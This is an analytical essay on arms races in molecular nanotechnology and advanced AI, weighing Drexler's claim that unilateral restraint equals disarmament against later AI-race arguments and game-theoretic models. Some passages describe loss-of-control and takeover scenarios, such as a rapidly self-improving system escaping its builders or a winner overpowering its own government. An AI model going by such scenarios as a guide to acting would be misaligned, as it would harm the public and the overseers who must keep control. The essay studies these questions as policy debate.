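# Arms races in molecular assembly and advanced AI: does holding back alone amount to disarmament?

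## Assemblers, advanced AI and what an arms race is

Molecular nanotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence could both quickly upset the balance of military power between states if they work as their proponents expect. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) that a democracy that suppressed these technologies on its own would in effect be disarming itself. Similar arguments now come up whenever someone proposes that the United States, China or a single AI company should slow down. Judging them requires some understanding of both technologies, how far each has come, and what "arms race" and "restraint" mean.

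### Assemblers and replicators

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build objects by placing molecules under programmed control. Ordinary chemistry mixes reagents in a solution and relies on random motion to bring the right molecules together. An assembler would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and push it into place, so that position decides which bond forms. This is called mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that physical force supplies whatever energy the reaction needs. Living cells contain a rough counterpart, the ribosome, which builds proteins from instructions in the genes.

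The 1986 design, which Freitas and Merkle quote, resembles a factory smaller than a biological cell, with conveyor belts inside and working arms outside. An advanced version might have a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. Its arms would also build copies of the assembler, which would make it a replicator. The Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* defines a replicator as a system that can copy itself when it has raw materials and energy. Because the copies also make copies, the number of machines doubles with each round, growing from one to about a thousand after ten rounds and about a million after twenty.

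Drexler later emphasized a tamer design. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he describes desktop-sized "nanofactories" that would turn cheap chemicals into finished goods. A single molecular device inside one might carry out about 100 million reactions a second, and a nanofactory could make the parts of another nanofactory. He also rejects an idea that critics had attributed to him, a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

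Assemblers would clearly be of military interest even if they were not universal. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium among the worrying products. A country could make them quickly and cheaply from common materials, with a very small industrial base. The better-known fear is "grey goo", in which runaway replicators consume the Earth's resources. Drexler told the overview's researchers that this could not happen by accident and that other dangers would arrive sooner.

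### What laboratories can do in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone could. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that a tool would have to control too many atoms at once ("fat fingers") and would be unable to release a reactive fragment at its destination ("sticky fingers"). Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive than a review by the US National Academy of Sciences. GiveWell noted that the US review identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but the reviewers thought nobody could yet predict the speed or error rates of such a system.

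Experiments have since begun to bear on Smalley's objection. The work closest to Drexler's idea comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, whose researchers have inverted the scanning tunnelling microscope. The usual instrument maps a flat surface by moving a sharp metal tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. In the Ottawa version, a flat silicon chip moves instead, and tall molecules standing on the surface below it serve as the tips. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe using this arrangement to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

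Adding atoms is harder. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they placed carbon on silicon in a vacuum, four degrees above absolute zero:

1. The operators strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a pair of reactive sites.
2. They choose a molecule that stands on three legs and holds up two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom, and they knock the iodine off with a raised voltage.
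3. They switch the voltage off and bring chip and molecule together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each approach, until carbon bonds to silicon.
4. They pull back. The bond between the carbon and the molecule breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The first carbon pair landed as intended in 184 of 197 attempts. The team also arranged nine pairs in an X and extended pairs into chains of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so a run with no correction would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. These rates are good for chemistry but poor for manufacturing. Drexler's assembler has a million atoms, and at 93 per cent a step, even a hundred steps in a row would all succeed only about once in a thousand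 tries.

Better tools may narrow the gap. The same molecule deposited its carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 tries, and in many of the others it tore out a silicon atom. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) swapped one germanium atom in the tool for carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 tries, and in 100 of 100 at the warmer temperature of liquid nitrogen. Smalley's fingers problem therefore looks like one of tool design, at least for these few reactions.

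These results call for caution, partly because they all come from one company and the co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted mechanosynthesis for over two decades. The researchers also identify their products largely by comparing images with simulations, and images at this scale have misled careful researchers before. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, recall that their group at Nottingham once saw bright threads between molecules exactly where hydrogen bonds should lie. Physicists in Prague then showed that small movements of the probe could produce such threads. That was a different instrument, and Cowie and colleagues offer several separate lines of evidence for their reading, but a second laboratory should repeat the work before anyone relies on it. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an account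 from a cryonics newsletter with good reason to be hopeful, lists independent replication among the open questions, along with reloading the tools and running many of them in parallel. It too denies that the experiments amount to an assembler.

Other groups arrange far more atoms, but they do so within an existing solid. *Scientists Came Closer to the Ability to Arrange Atoms at Will* (Haikelson, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, reports that a team at MIT placed about 40,000 atoms in a planned pattern inside a crystal. This is a long way from building a machine out of atoms.

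### Why Drexler joined assemblers to AI

His first reason was that a machine with thousands of molecular parts needs an enormous amount of design work, and software that could do the work of engineers would get it done sooner. Assemblers could in turn make much better computers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) projects machines that perform 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second for each watt of power.

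The other reason was military. Both technologies could quickly multiply a state's power because they are easy to copy. A replicator copies hardware, and the owner of a trained AI system can run as many copies of the software as the available chips allow.

AI is already helping with molecular assembly on a small scale. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers gave an AI system control of a microscope and rewarded it for each molecule it moved to the right place. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb in about 900 steps over 25 hours, though a person occasionally had to repair the microscope's tip. Each move took about a minute, in which time Drexler's nanofactory device would perform about six billion reactions.

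The two technologies are therefore at very different stages. Assemblers are still a proposal with a few encouraging experiments behind it. AI is a commercial product that companies improve from month to month, and governments already treat it as a matter of national security. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. One of Drexler's two interviewers in 2015 was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

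### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up weapons, or the technology behind them, each largely in response to what the others do or might do. Two states that both modernise their armies for domestic reasons are not racing, however much they spend. Some races are about quantity, as when each side counts the other's missiles, but a race for assemblers or superintelligence would be about getting there first. A state that feared losing might use force. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, suggested to GiveWell that one nation might do so to keep another from getting there.

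Arms races can start without an aggressor. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a state starts an assembler programme purely to improve its defences. Its neighbour cannot be sure of that motive and can see that a factory able to make sensors could also make attack drones, so it starts its own programme. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry and speeds up, and both end up poorer and more frightened.

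The dilemma is real because doing nothing is also dangerous. If the neighbour did mean harm, the state that refrained would face it unprepared.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this situation. In each table below, states A and B decide separately whether to hold back or race. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

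**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
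|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. Only one pair of values has changed, so that each state now prefers shared restraint to winning the race alone, perhaps because it thinks the technology is dangerous even to its owner. A's best choice is then to hold back if it expects B to hold back, and to race if it expects B to race.

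In a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to make holding back the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence only makes racing more tempting, so an agreement needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. When the game repeats many times, the threat of future retaliation can act as that penalty, but the threat is much weaker if one side might win so completely that there is no later round.

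If we treat the numbers as amounts and let *p* be the chance that B holds back, then in the stag hunt A can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better once *p* passes one half. If being the only one to hold back means conquest, and we therefore replace the 1 with −10, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. A state that really prefers mutual restraint will still race if it thinks that holding back alone would be ruinous and that its rival will only *probably* hold back. So people can disagree about holding back because they disagree about which game the states are in or about how bad the worst outcome is, and they may agree on one of these but not the other.

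### Disarmament, restraint and their degrees

Disarmament means giving up a weapon one already has, while restraint means forgoing one that nobody has yet. A state that scraps its missiles is immediately weaker. A state that declines to develop assemblers keeps its existing forces, and becomes weaker only if a rival succeeds and those forces prove useless against the result. Calling restraint "disarmament" assumes that both will happen. The distinction is less clear with AI, since withdrawing a system already in military use is disarmament in the ordinary sense, while declining to train a more capable successor is restraint.

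Restraint is unilateral when one state or company holds back with no matching commitment from its rivals, and conditional when it says it will hold back only if they do too. It also comes in degrees. *Slowing* means continuing work at a lower rate. *Pausing* means stopping work for a set time, or until some test is met, while keeping the staff, equipment and knowledge together. If its rival continues at the same pace, a state that pauses for six months would see a two-year lead shrink to 18 months, or fall six months behind if the two were level.

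*Forgoing military uses* means keeping the technology but not making military products with it. Drexler has suggested nanofactories that could make only a limited range of goods, excluding weapons. But whoever can build a restricted factory can probably build an unrestricted one, so the promise is only as reliable as the means of checking it.

*Renouncing* the technology goes furthest. The computer scientist Bill Joy called this "relinquishment", choosing not to develop something because it is too dangerous. Specialists move to other fields and laboratories close, so a state that changes its mind may need years to recover its position. Drexler warned about suppression, which belongs at this end of the range. An argument that succeeds against renunciation can easily fail against a six-month pause.

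## The argument that holding back alone is disarmament

Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, spends barely a page on his warning about disarmament. It comes in chapter 12, where he goes through the ways in which people might try to stop assemblers and advanced AI, and it concerns only one of them: a popular movement that persuades its own city, country or alliance to ban the research. He calls this "local suppression". Some of the steps he relies on are in the chapter before, which covers the military uses of the two technologies. Together they make the following argument:

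1. A popular movement can stop research only where the people hold power, which in practice means the democracies.
2. Research goes on elsewhere, so another state gets there first and becomes the "leading force", Drexler's term for whoever is first to develop assemblers.
3. That state will probably be more repressive than the democracies that stood aside.
4. It can build an overwhelming military force very quickly, because assemblers copy themselves and AI systems can design better AI systems.
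5. With that force it can seize and rule territory, or exterminate the people who live there. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot rule one.
6. Neither peaceful protest nor guerrilla war can drive out such a ruler.
7. A democracy that suppresses the technologies alone is therefore disarming itself "in a situation where resistance cannot work".

Drexler claims in one sentence of chapter 12 that resistance must fail, writing that an aggressive state could subdue "even a nation of Gandhis". He gives the reason in chapter 11. Rulers have always needed the people they rule as workers, soldiers and police, which is why strikes and mass disobedience can bring a government down. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would need none of them. Machines would make its goods, and AI systems would replace its engineers, administrators and even leaders, so a strike would not deprive it of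 anything it needed. The state could also fill a country with tiny surveillance devices and have software listen to every conversation, so guerrillas would have nowhere to meet.

The weakest step in the argument is from "we stop" to "somebody worse gets there first". It assumes that another state wants the technology and can develop it without the leader's help. Drexler himself thought in 1986 that the democracies led the world in software and biotechnology. If other states were mostly copying them, a halt by the democracies would have slowed those states too, at least for a while. The next state in line also need not be a dictatorship. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book on nanotechnology, describes a future in which second-generation assemblers in Japan are already making sensors and electronic devices. An American ban in that world would give the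 lead to an ally.

There is also a gap between what an aggressive state *could* do with such power and what it would do. To see how much these gaps matter, take some made-up numbers and suppose that each of four things has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it: another state takes the lead, it is repressive, its advantage is overwhelming, and it goes on to conquer. The chance of conquest is then 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. Even 6 per cent would be a terrible risk, so Drexler's argument doesn't require near-certainty. But he still has to weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of going ahead, and the answer could easily be different at 6 per cent than at 41.

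### Why the bomb seemed different

When Drexler was writing, large movements in Western Europe were calling on their governments to give up nuclear weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. He did not join them, but he conceded that disarmament combined with popular resistance made "some degree of sense".

His reason is that nuclear weapons can destroy an army or terrify a city, but nobody can govern with them, and they had failed to put down guerrilla wars and unrest. A country that gave up its bombs would therefore still have one defence, because an enemy that wanted its land or factories would have to send in soldiers and officials, and the population could make their work impossible. Drexler observed that even the most ruthless police have no use for nuclear weapons but do have a use for "bugs, drugs, assassins", all of which the new technologies could supply.

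This slightly understates the risk of nuclear disarmament. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy a neighbour's city unless the neighbour gives up a province. It can do this without occupying the neighbour, so a plan for strikes and sabotage under occupation would not stop it.

Still, the comparison shows what is special about Drexler's case, which is that he can tolerate disarmament only while the people who disarm could still make themselves ungovernable. Anyone who applies his argument to AI therefore has to show that AI would let a foreign power run a country against the will of nearly everyone in it. Showing that AI makes armies stronger is not enough, since many inventions have done that without making it suicidal to fall behind.

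### What Drexler did not conclude

Drexler rejected racing as fast as possible, even though this argument could easily be taken as a case for it. He also rejected stopping everyone else by force.

He thought force would fail because secret research is too hard to find. Military pressure alone would not end that research, so one power would have to conquer and occupy rivals that had nuclear weapons. He added in an endnote that even occupying only the research laboratories would take roughly as much coercion as conquest. The conqueror would then have to suppress its own research as well, and watch the whole world without ever relaxing.

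He objects to an all-out effort by one side because of how the other side would see it. A project of this size would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, so the Soviet leadership would hear of it. If it were a secret military programme, Soviet analysts would not know its purpose and would have to consider that it might produce a subtle and decisive weapon, perhaps based on programmable "germs". A government that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to attack now. That reason would become stronger as the democracies raced harder and hid more.

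He was no more hopeful about a balance of power, because he thought that with these technologies falling even a day behind could be fatal. He considered joint development with the Soviet Union more practical than it sounded, but on its own it would leave both sides with fearsome weapons and no defense against them.

He recommended that the democracies keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution" while doing whatever they could to look unthreatening. The institutions in charge should be as open as their mission allowed and hard to divert from their stated purpose, so that even opponents might come to trust them a little. They should invite the Soviets to take part, since even a refused offer would give some evidence of good intentions. The democracies should also avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory.

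That last promise is hard to reconcile with chapter 11, where Drexler expects the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He says that if the outcome of a race is in doubt, the leading force will probably use its strength to make sure no opponent catches up. A Soviet official who read both chapters would have learned that the West had no designs on Soviet territory but might permanently prevent the Soviet Union from becoming its equal, and he might reasonably have given the second point more weight. Drexler saw that his plan made a nonthreatening posture "doubly difficult to achieve", but he never explained how to stop a rival from catching up without threatening it.

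### How a lead buys time

Drexler wanted a lead because he expected a period of danger after the first assembler, when people could build a harmful replicator but not a defence against it. The replicator would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The defences he had in mind, which he called "active shields", would also have to be built with assemblers. If a rival got assemblers during this period, the leader would face the threat undefended, but a leader far enough ahead could finish its shields first.

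He suggested several precautions in the meantime. Researchers could work in sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb, each with a workspace no wider than a human hair and a charge that would burn up the contents if anyone tried to get in. The public could have assemblers that made only harmless products, and people who already had cheap houses and medicines from these machines would have less reason to develop or steal a more dangerous kind. The leading force could also hide or destroy its records of how it built the first assemblers, though he expected this only to delay imitators.

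The leader can be sure of finishing the protection in time only if *L* − *E* is greater than *D*, where *L* is its estimate of its lead in months, *E* is how much too high that estimate might be, and *D* is the extra time it needs to build the protection. Suppose the leader thinks it is 24 months ahead, could be overestimating by 9, and needs 12 to build the protection. It then has at least 3 months to spare. If it could be overestimating by 15 months, it can count on a lead of only 9 months and might not finish in time, even though its actual lead is the same.

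This means that reducing the leader's uncertainty about its rival by a month helps it exactly as much as adding a month to its lead, and unlike going faster, it need not frighten anybody. A leader that is two years ahead but does not know it will behave like one that is level with its rival, which may be why Drexler wrote of a *comfortable* lead and warned that "if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic".

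Drexler's own plan therefore includes some delay. He wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready, and he thought pressure from activists would be essential to achieving it. A state that is well ahead and pauses for six months before a dangerous step is doing what he asked for. His warning applies only if the pause lasts long enough for someone else to take the lead.

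A lead protects nobody until the government that holds it gives some of it up to proceed more carefully, which is always uncomfortable. Each month of caution brings the rival a month closer, so a government that fears losing its lead can always find a reason to wait for a bigger one before slowing down. Drexler did not say how large a lead would be enough, or who would decide when to slow down. Without some answer to that, a government that sets out to keep a lead for the sake of safety can end up using safety as an excuse to race.

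### Two charges of defeatism

Drexler also had something to say about morale. Near the end of the chapter he calls despair "contagious and obnoxious", and he thinks it unjustified as well. He considers whether people are too wicked, too stupid or too lazy to handle the new technologies, and worries most about laziness. As evidence that stupidity need not be fatal he offers the Moon landings, which succeeded although no single person ever knew how to get there, and the fact that no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. People of limited ability can build institutions that are more reliable than they are. (His evidence is slightly selective. He credits the Moon programme with no deaths *in space*, which leaves out the three astronauts who died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967.)

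He was much less patient with campaigns to stop the research. He argued that even if they achieved nothing, they would use up the time and passion of the people who cared most about the danger and start fights with concerned researchers who might have been allies. He listed blocking research among the "deadly pseudo-solutions" that ought to lose the battle of ideas.

Drexler believes that democracies can build institutions to handle a concentration of power greater than any in history, but thinks a worldwide ban is almost impossible to negotiate and enforce. Critics can reply that it is odd to call doubts about the institutions defeatist and doubts about the ban realistic. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Bill Joy, blame such thinking on the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy. They argue that when prophets ignore society, they make the dangers look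 enormous, the solutions tiny and the future unavoidable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further in *Revolutionary and familiar, inevitable and precarious*, arguing that stories about the future of nanotechnology affect how the people with a stake in it understand their own interests, and so help to determine what happens.

In a stag hunt, where restraint depends on trust, experts in both countries could make agreement impossible by announcing that it is, because each state would become more suspicious of the other and both would race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the announcement would change nothing, because both states would have raced anyway. The reverse charge therefore holds only if the rivals would prefer to stop together.

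Neither charge tells us whether a ban would work, because a discouraging opinion can be correct. I don't think the two charges are equally good, and the reverse charge is rather unfair to Drexler. He gives definite reasons for doubting a ban, chiefly that it is hard to check whether everyone is keeping it, and he favours "the right kinds of international agreements". Someone who disagrees has to answer those reasons rather than just call them defeatist.

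Drexler's own charge has less support, because it assumes without evidence that people who campaign for a halt would otherwise do something more useful. His prediction about researchers also looks doubtful now. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down together, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Their proposal is much milder than the suppression Drexler had in mind, but it came from the people he expected such demands to alienate.

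The reverse charge is stronger against a government than against a commentator, who can only forecast whether the great powers will agree. A president who says they never will is partly announcing a decision, because his own refusal is enough to make it true.

### The argument in the AI race

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest restatement of Drexler's argument as applied to AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, replaces the Soviet Union with China and keeps nearly every step. Aschenbrenner says that rivals will not stop and that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone else, even rivals with nuclear weapons. He also argues that resistance would fail, for much the same reason as Drexler. Robot soldiers and police that always obey one leader would end coups and popular revolts, so a dictatorship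 could last indefinitely.

Aschenbrenner is more specific than Drexler about what a lead is for. He thinks the critical period will be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, and that developers may need to pause for about six months during it to make sure they can control what they have built. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to pause, which he calls "cashing in" that part, but he expects a country only two months ahead to keep racing.

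Aschenbrenner drops most of Drexler's efforts to seem unthreatening. Drexler wanted open institutions and an early invitation to the Soviets, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the laboratories and offer China a deal only once the United States is clearly going to win. China would then accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. He acknowledges that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous" and hopes the deal will head off a last attempt at sabotage. But those incentives would be strongest in the months before a Chinese defeat became certain, when China would not yet have been offered a deal.

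Aschenbrenner's evidence about China also weakens a step his argument depends on. He describes leading Chinese models of the time as close copies of American open releases, and expects China to catch up largely by stealing American algorithms. If that was right, an American halt in 2024 would have left China with much less to copy or steal. It may no longer be right, because *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) describes a Chinese AI industry that sustains itself and is approaching parity with the American one. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the essay's forecasts, finds that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls came instead of the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

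Official American policy also treats AI as a race, but it omits Drexler's claim that the loser faces conquest and cannot resist. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The plan shares Drexler's belief that rivals will press ahead and that it matters who leads, but without the threat of conquest, falling behind is a serious loss rather than disarmament in his sense. The White House compares the contest to the space race, and the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon.

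The plan also focuses mainly on extending the lead. To keep China behind, it proposes tighter controls on chip exports, new controls on parts of chipmaking machines, and ways of checking where advanced chips end up. It says too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reads the whole document as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The plan has sections on controlling AI systems and testing them for dangerous abilities, but none on what the country would do with a lead if a test found such abilities.

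One passage does come close to Drexler's idea of a lead as time. According to it, dangers in the most advanced American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. A country that is a year ahead can therefore learn of a new kind of cyberattack a year before it has to defend against one. This is a good reason to want a lead, and it does not depend on conquest. But it works only if the adversary does not already have the model, and the same plan encourages American developers to release models that anyone in the world can download.

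Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker, also argues against restraint. He calls proposals for AI treaties and pauses "both unwise and unlikely to succeed", mainly because he thinks nobody could reliably check compliance. He too expects rivals to continue. But most of his essay is about drones, and the advantage he describes builds up over years through factories, training data, AI systems and military organisation, so a country can fall behind without a rival making a sudden breakthrough. He says an American plan from December 2025 to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027 would reach about one-twentieth of Ukraine's output.

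Ferguson's evidence does not support the claim that resistance is useless, and some of it points the other way. Ukraine, with a much smaller population and economy than Russia, has used drones and AI to turn the front into a strip 20 miles wide where people rarely survive for long, and Ferguson says that Russia can no longer advance. In this war the technology has been good for stopping an army from taking ground, but it has not yet been shown to work for governing a hostile population. Ferguson would reply that Russia is incompetent and that AI favours large powers over small ones, which may be true. But if AI does favour large powers, a pause between the United States and China would not need the "universal compliance" that he says makes the idea hopeless, because the two could stay ahead of everyone else. He discloses that he has invested in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI companies, all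 of which stand to lose from a pause.

President Trump gave the shortest version of this argument. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". According to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. The Straits Times reports that he called the companies' warnings "a hoax" the next day. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but also said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

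Trump keeps the belief that someone will win the race but drops nearly everything else in the argument, including the caution that was Drexler's reason for wanting a lead. Winning helps with the risks only if someone uses the lead to reduce them, and Drexler and Aschenbrenner both describe how that might happen. A president who thinks the warnings are a hoax has no reason to give up even a month of the lead for that purpose.

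David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei had said that one company acting alone would not be enough. Sacks has a point, at least about disarmament. When one American company pauses, its American competitors benefit first, and the country as a whole may lose very little. Drexler's warning was about a whole country or alliance stopping, so it applies to a single company only if that company is so far ahead of its domestic rivals that its pause would let China take the lead.

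## The argument that racing endangers the racer too

Drexler's warning assumes that whoever builds the technology first will be able to use it. If so, a state that forgoes a weapon its enemy will have is at the enemy's mercy. But if nobody will be able to control the machine, holding back alone is not disarmament, because the state gives up nothing it could have used.

Biological weapons come fairly close to this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mention an argument that states have seldom used them, despite a weak treaty, because they are quite likely to infect the user. Even making them is dangerous. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed more than 100 people in Sverdlovsk. A state that gives up such weapons while its rival keeps them loses fairly little.

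A state that holds back from developing germ weapons is still not safe, because a germ that escapes from a rival's laboratory can reach it. The same goes for superintelligence. If disaster is certain whoever builds it, a state loses nothing by staying out of the race, but it benefits only if its absence makes the rival slower, more careful or more willing to stop. The case for holding back alone therefore depends on showing both that control is likely to fail and that one side's restraint makes failure less likely overall. Most people who warn about the technology argue that control is likely to fail but say much less about the effect of restraint.

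### Relinquishment and its critics

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He worried most about self-replication, because cheap equipment might one day allow a single person to release something that copies itself, whereas only states could afford nuclear weapons. He proposed relinquishment, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and hoped that scientists of good conscience would refuse to work on the most dangerous technologies.

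Winning a race does not protect a country from the danger Joy had in mind, because every laboratory that learns to make replicators is another place from which they could escape. His argument can therefore hold even if the winner controls its own machines perfectly, as long as it cannot keep the knowledge to itself.

According to Singularity Weblog, there was a huge outcry, and critics called Joy a Luddite. Kurzweil wrote a response, and his website also republished *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay that calls Joy's ideas about relinquishment "unrealistic". This objection is serious because refusal binds only the people who refuse, so the most scrupulous scientists would leave the field to less scrupulous ones. Joy's proposal works if nearly everyone adopts it, so it is a weak argument for one country to stop.

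Brown and Duguid looked to society for a remedy rather than to individual refusal, and their main example was genetically modified food. The industry had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years protesters, regulators and shoppers had forced Monsanto to suspend its research on sterile seeds, without scientists having to resign. A company that had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops. On replicators, Brown and Duguid quoted Ralph Merkle's point that artificial self-replicating systems work only in carefully controlled environments, so whoever controls the environment can stop the copying.

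The food example is less reassuring than it looks, because seed companies have customers who can refuse to buy and military laboratories don't. Europeans could also reject modified corn without worrying that a country that accepted it would conquer them. Brown and Duguid's confidence about AI also looks misplaced now. They listed software that handles ordinary language among the things forever around the next corner, and cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. They did say that new technologies might require "radically new institutions", which is a much safer claim than that the existing ones would cope.

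### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

They argue first that racing risks war. If China or Russia believes that an American superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless, it has a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing either. It could try to keep the project secret, but one so large is hard to hide. Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead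 that would give it time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Security does not solve the problem. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears, but a rival that can't steal it has more reason to use force.

A project that escapes attack may still lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that what gives a system its advantage also makes it dangerous to its builder. A system can overwhelm every army in the world only if it improves too quickly for rivals to catch up. Losing control of a system that powerful would be the worst case, and quick improvement leaves the least time to develop new methods of control.

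The last danger comes from winning the race, because whoever controls such a system could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one. Drexler and Aschenbrenner both argued that people under a foreign ruler could not resist once machines had replaced workers, soldiers and police. The same would be true under a domestic ruler, so a democracy that won the race might still lose what it had been trying to protect.

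This is a good argument against someone who believes in a sudden, decisive lead, but it is weak against the slower contest described in official American policy. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and distinguish a policy of keeping a general technological lead over China from one of racing to superintelligence. Their claim that fast progress makes control harder is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than measurements.

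Katzke and Futerman also do not tell the United States to stop alone. In one of their examples, the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would be equally bad for the United States whether or not China kept control. A government that cares most about national survival will then build superintelligence, despite the danger to humanity. Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Compton's position is an argument for unilateral restraint, but Katzke and Futerman call it extreme and say they do not need it.

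They want both sides to hold back together, and they think this is achievable because the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's number comes first.) Holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so they conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect.

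That conclusion depends heavily on the 0, which implies that a state that holds back alone does only slightly worse than one in a mutual race. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that the winner gains a decisive military advantage. If we replace the 0 with −80, the threshold rises from 11 to 91 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is just as deadly as defeat. If we set the payoff for a mutual race to −80 as well, holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will hold back too. The disagreement is therefore about how much worse it is to be beaten than to take part in the race.

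The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more certain of disaster, but he doesn't propose a halt by one country either. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he wanted the members of an international agreement to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He and Nate Soares expanded their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the title is true, everyone would have to be stopped, and one country's restraint would matter mainly as a step towards that.

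### How competition wears away safety

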